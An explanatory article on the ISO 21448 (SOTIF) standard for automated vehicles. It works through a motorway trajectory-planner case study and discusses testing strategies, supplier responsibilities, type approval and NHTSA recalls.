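Handing over authority to the driver works best when the system can detect its own limitation. In ISO's example, ice blocks a sensor and the driver has to respond. The car can check for a blocked sensor, but if it has no rule for potholes, nothing triggers a request for help as it approaches one, though an attentive driver may still intervene. A level 4 system has to reach a safer state by itself, and the way it does so can also be badly specified, as with the sudden braking after a lost connection in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*.

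Misuse can involve either kind of insufficiency. Suppose a driver falls asleep while using a hands-free level 2 system. If the specification didn't require the car to monitor the driver, the specification is insufficient, and the engineers would add monitoring. If the car has a monitoring camera that cannot see through sunglasses, its performance is insufficient, and the engineers would improve the monitoring.

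Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) grouped remedies in a similar way for a generic level 3 motorway system in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that used the 2019 SOTIF specification. They arranged most of their design improvements by component, with tables for the camera, the radar, satellite positioning and maps, and nine algorithms. An engineer can look up a remedy without first classifying the insufficiency.

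### Fourteen insufficiencies in one planner

In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Mirko Conrad and Georg Schildbach apply ISO 21448 to a trajectory planner, which decides the car's path and speed. Their planner uses model predictive control. Every 50 milliseconds, it predicts how the car would move over the next six seconds under different steering and drive commands. It then looks for the path with the lowest total penalty, which increases when the car leaves the middle of the lane, approaches obstacles or steers abruptly. Constraints rule out paths that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule.

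Conrad and Schildbach found 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 numbered triggering conditions for driving on German motorways. They explain ISO's two kinds of insufficiency but do not sort the 14 into them. The labels in this table are therefore suggestions:

| Insufficiency of the planner | Plausible label | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot help form a rescue lane for ambulances in a traffic jam | Specification | A new driving mode, which the rest of the vehicle must request |
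| Cannot avoid an obstacle by driving between two lanes or on the shoulder | Specification | A mode that relaxes the lane rules but still forbids collisions |
| Ignores a vehicle close behind | Specification | Discourage hard braking and take the gap behind into account |
| Can get stuck where the right of way is unclear | Specification | Model how other drivers react, which is still a research topic |
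| May not find a path in time | Performance | Allow up to 180 milliseconds of computing instead of 30 |
| Plans too short a time ahead to stop from high speed | Either | A lower maximum speed |
| Uses a tyre model that is too simple for slippery roads | Either | A more accurate tyre model, and no driving below 4 °C |

The six-second limit shows why some labels are uncertain. It is a number in the specification, so someone could call it an insufficiency of specification. But a longer plan takes more computing, which suggests a performance insufficiency. The remedy is the same in both cases. The maximum speed, v, depends on the number of planning steps, N, the length of each step, t, and the strongest deceleration the road allows, a:

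v = N × t × a

With 120 steps of 0.05 seconds, the car has six seconds to stop. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it can drive at up to 130 km/h. At 4 m/s², the limit falls to 86 km/h. The original ODD allowed roads so slippery that a car could brake at only about 1.5 m/s², which would limit it to roughly 32 km/h.

A remedy for one insufficiency can make another worse. The planner and the controller that follows its path could react to each other and make the car oscillate. To prevent this, Conrad and Schildbach leave the first four steps of each plan unchanged, which delays the planner's reaction to new events by 200 milliseconds. At 130 km/h the car travels about 7 metres in that time, which matters if a boar runs onto the road. They consider the delay acceptable because human drivers typically take 600 to 1,000 milliseconds to react. They also restrict the car to motorways with game fences.

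The planner's status codes could help an analyst find a cause. One means that no permissible path exists, and another means that the planner has not found a path but one may exist. Running out of time while a path exists is a performance insufficiency. If no path is permissible but the car could physically avoid the obstacle, the constraints may be wrong. Conrad and Schildbach assign a third case, in which the code itself is incorrect, to functional safety as a software fault.

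One proposal is a backup planner for situations in which the main planner has established that no path is permissible. The backup would have a better tyre model, use a different solution method, run on a separate computer and apply no traffic or comfort rules. If it finds a path, the main planner's rules or tyre model must have excluded that path, but the log would not show which.

Conrad and Schildbach report no measurements of the effect of any of these changes and recommend an extensive simulation study as future work. They also say it is unclear whether many of the triggering conditions they took from earlier literature affect the planner or some other part of the car. Their work shows that engineers can choose remedies without labels, but not that these remedies make the car safer.

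### Testing against the specification and against the world

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification. This can reveal a performance insufficiency, since testers can see the system fall short of the specification, but it cannot show that the specification is wrong, because testers use that same specification to judge which results are correct.

The planner study illustrates this limit. Conrad and Schildbach propose simulating extreme combinations, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the most steeply banked road, and checking the results against the planner's requirements. These simulations could reveal paths that the car cannot follow, but not the missing rescue lane, because no requirement mentions one. Conrad and Schildbach found that gap by thinking through situations that occur on motorways.

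The original design rules exclude vehicles behind the car in the same lane from the collision constraints. A test of that rule would pass even if the car braked sharply and the vehicle behind ran into it. But the same document also requires the planner to avoid collisions with all moving obstacles. A reviewer could find the conflict by comparing the two sentences, without running a simulation.

Validation, by contrast, compares the system with its acceptance criteria, which limit the risk. ISO describes it as assurance, based on examination and tests, that the system will meet those criteria. A collision from behind counts towards the risk regardless of the design rules. But the test has to resemble real traffic. If engineers build a simulator on the assumption that nobody drives too close behind, it will contain the same mistake as the specification.

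### Repeating a scenario or searching for new ones

A performance insufficiency usually appears in only some runs of a scenario, so testers have to repeat the scenario to measure how often it occurs. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of runs, a single run would probably not reveal the problem. With 150 independent runs, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

A wrong rule in the specification usually shows up in a single run, but testers have to find the right situation first. A team that can do 1,500 runs could repeat 10 scenarios 150 times each or try 1,500 different scenarios once. Repetition is better for measuring a known performance problem, while trying more scenarios is more likely to reveal gaps in the specification. Teams rarely know in advance which kind of problem they have, so they need both.

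ISO divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Clause 10 covers how to evaluate known scenarios, and Clause 11 covers how to evaluate unknown ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Language models describe scenes, for example with clutter, a narrow passage or an object that blocks the view, and a simulator turns the descriptions into layouts. If the navigation software then violates a safety boundary, the program flags the scenario for engineers, who can modify the system.

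This search can find situations that the engineers overlooked, but the engineers still have to define the safety boundary. If the boundary does not cover blocking an ambulance, the program will not flag a car that blocks one. Engineers also have to trace each violation to its cause before they can choose between a better sensor and a better rule.

ISO explicitly ties the amount of evidence to a different classification, which is whether an insufficiency is dangerous alone or only in combination with others. In a passage quoted in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, ISO allows lower validation targets for the second kind, called multiple-point insufficiencies, if they are sufficiently independent. A shared specification insufficiency can undermine that independence. A camera and a radar may have different physical weaknesses, but if engineers specified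 the same detection range for both and that range is too short, both will report a pedestrian too late.

### Carmakers and their suppliers

Carmakers often buy detectors and planners from other companies. If a contract requires a detector to find pedestrians at 50 metres and it manages only 40, the supplier has to improve it. If the contract requires only 35 metres and the detector achieves this, the supplier can reply that it delivered what the carmaker ordered. The supplier therefore tends to be responsible for a problem classified as a "performance insufficiency", and the carmaker for one classified as an "insufficiency of specification".

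The division is less simple when the supplier writes the specification. Besides a clause on distributed development (4.4.2), ISO 21448 has one for a component that a supplier develops without knowing the whole vehicle (4.4.3). ISO calls this a SOTIF-related element out of context. Conrad and Schildbach treat their planner as such an element and describe the duties on each side:

- The supplier makes assumptions about how vehicles will use the component, and derives from them which insufficiencies may occur and how often.
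- It documents these assumptions, along with the triggering conditions it has found and the insufficiencies they activate.
- The carmaker establishes through its own SOTIF work whether the assumptions hold in its vehicle.

Werling and colleagues complain that ISO is vague about how to derive component targets from the risk of the whole vehicle. This matters for the supplier, which has to choose a target before it knows which vehicle will use the component.

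The planner comes with a list of requirements for the carmaker. The vehicle must recognise a traffic jam that needs a rescue lane and request the right mode. It also needs a separate emergency planner for wrong-way drivers and for when neither the main planner nor its backup finds a path. If a carmaker accepts this list but leaves out the emergency planner, its specification has a gap. The supplier has moved the duty to act to the carmaker by documenting a limit, but the planner is no better at dealing with a wrong-way driver.

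This depends on careful wording. One printed requirement is that the road's actual friction must not deviate from the actual friction by more than a set tolerance. Conrad and Schildbach presumably meant that the estimated friction must not deviate from the actual friction by more than that tolerance. Every vehicle meets the requirement as written, including one that mistakes ice for dry asphalt.

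Some suppliers make their own safety arguments for their components. Bosch, for example, describes a strategy for validating a satellite-based positioning system for highly automated driving. The strategy runs from triggering conditions through tests to an argument for release under ISO 21448. A carmaker can gain confidence in the component from such an argument, but still has to check how the vehicle uses the position. Contracts and liability law also determine who pays for a failure, and courts do not have to follow ISO's classification.

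### Type approval and US recalls

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Putze and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. They also report that the German ordinance on autonomous driving requires a safety assessment that follows the state of the art, and that compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient.

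These provisions make SOTIF part of the approval process, but they refer to the standard as a whole. The UN requirement covers the assessor's competence, which includes understanding both kinds of insufficiency, but it does not cover how each hazard is classified. EU Regulation 2022/1426 and the newer UN rules on automated driving systems may treat the two kinds differently, so a manufacturer seeking approval under them would have to check their current wording.

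The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) reports that the country's infrastructure ministry is considering adding human factors to type approval for vehicles with driver assistance or automation. TNO draws on SOTIF for this work because a system can work as designed and still confuse its driver.

In the United States, NHTSA discussed functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600 under separate headings in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, published in the Federal Register in 2020. These headings do not separate the two insufficiencies within SOTIF. For recalls, NHTSA asks whether a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety" (NHTSA, quoted by Koopman and Widen).

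According to one paper, NHTSA treats a behaviour, design flaw or other issue as a safety defect if the agency can link it to a pattern of losses. The paper describes a recall that followed at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. Investigators had no single reproducible error, but the crashes had a common theme, which was that the system did not do enough to keep drivers within its ODD or make them watch the road.

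An engineer using ISO's terms would ask whether anyone had specified better driver monitoring and whether the system could have provided it. NHTSA acted without needing to answer either question. In other crashes, the manufacturer said it had intended drivers to avoid the dangerous situations themselves, but Koopman and Widen point out that such crashes kept happening. They add that NHTSA has not historically compared a vehicle's overall safety with that of human drivers when deciding whether a defect exists. A company could therefore face a recall for one dangerous behaviour even if its cars crashed less often than human drivers do.

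### The case for leaving out the label

An assessor could ask only for the causal chain and evidence that the remedy interrupts it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense, which combines a hardware fault with an environmental effect. The moisture might then blur the image, so that the car fails to detect a pedestrian and does not brake. Engineers could respond with a stronger lens, a check for blurred images and a safe stop when the check fails. The assessor can judge each measure by where it acts in the chain, without deciding which standard covers the blur.

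According to the same taxonomy, calibration errors from ageing may fall under either standard, depending on the safety analysis, but regular calibration checks could help in both cases.

An analyst may stop tracing the causes of a hazard too soon. If the analyst records only that the detector reported a pedestrian too late, the obvious remedy is a better detector. Engineers might then improve it until it reliably meets the same inadequate range requirement. Having to classify the insufficiency as one of specification or performance at least makes them ask whether the requirement was adequate.

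An assessor can classify an insufficiency by checking what the specification required of each element and whether meeting that requirement would have prevented the harm. If so, the element needs to perform better or the car must avoid the conditions in which it fails. If not, someone has to change the requirement and test the result against something other than that requirement. Sometimes both are necessary, as when a camera falls short of a requirement that was already too low.
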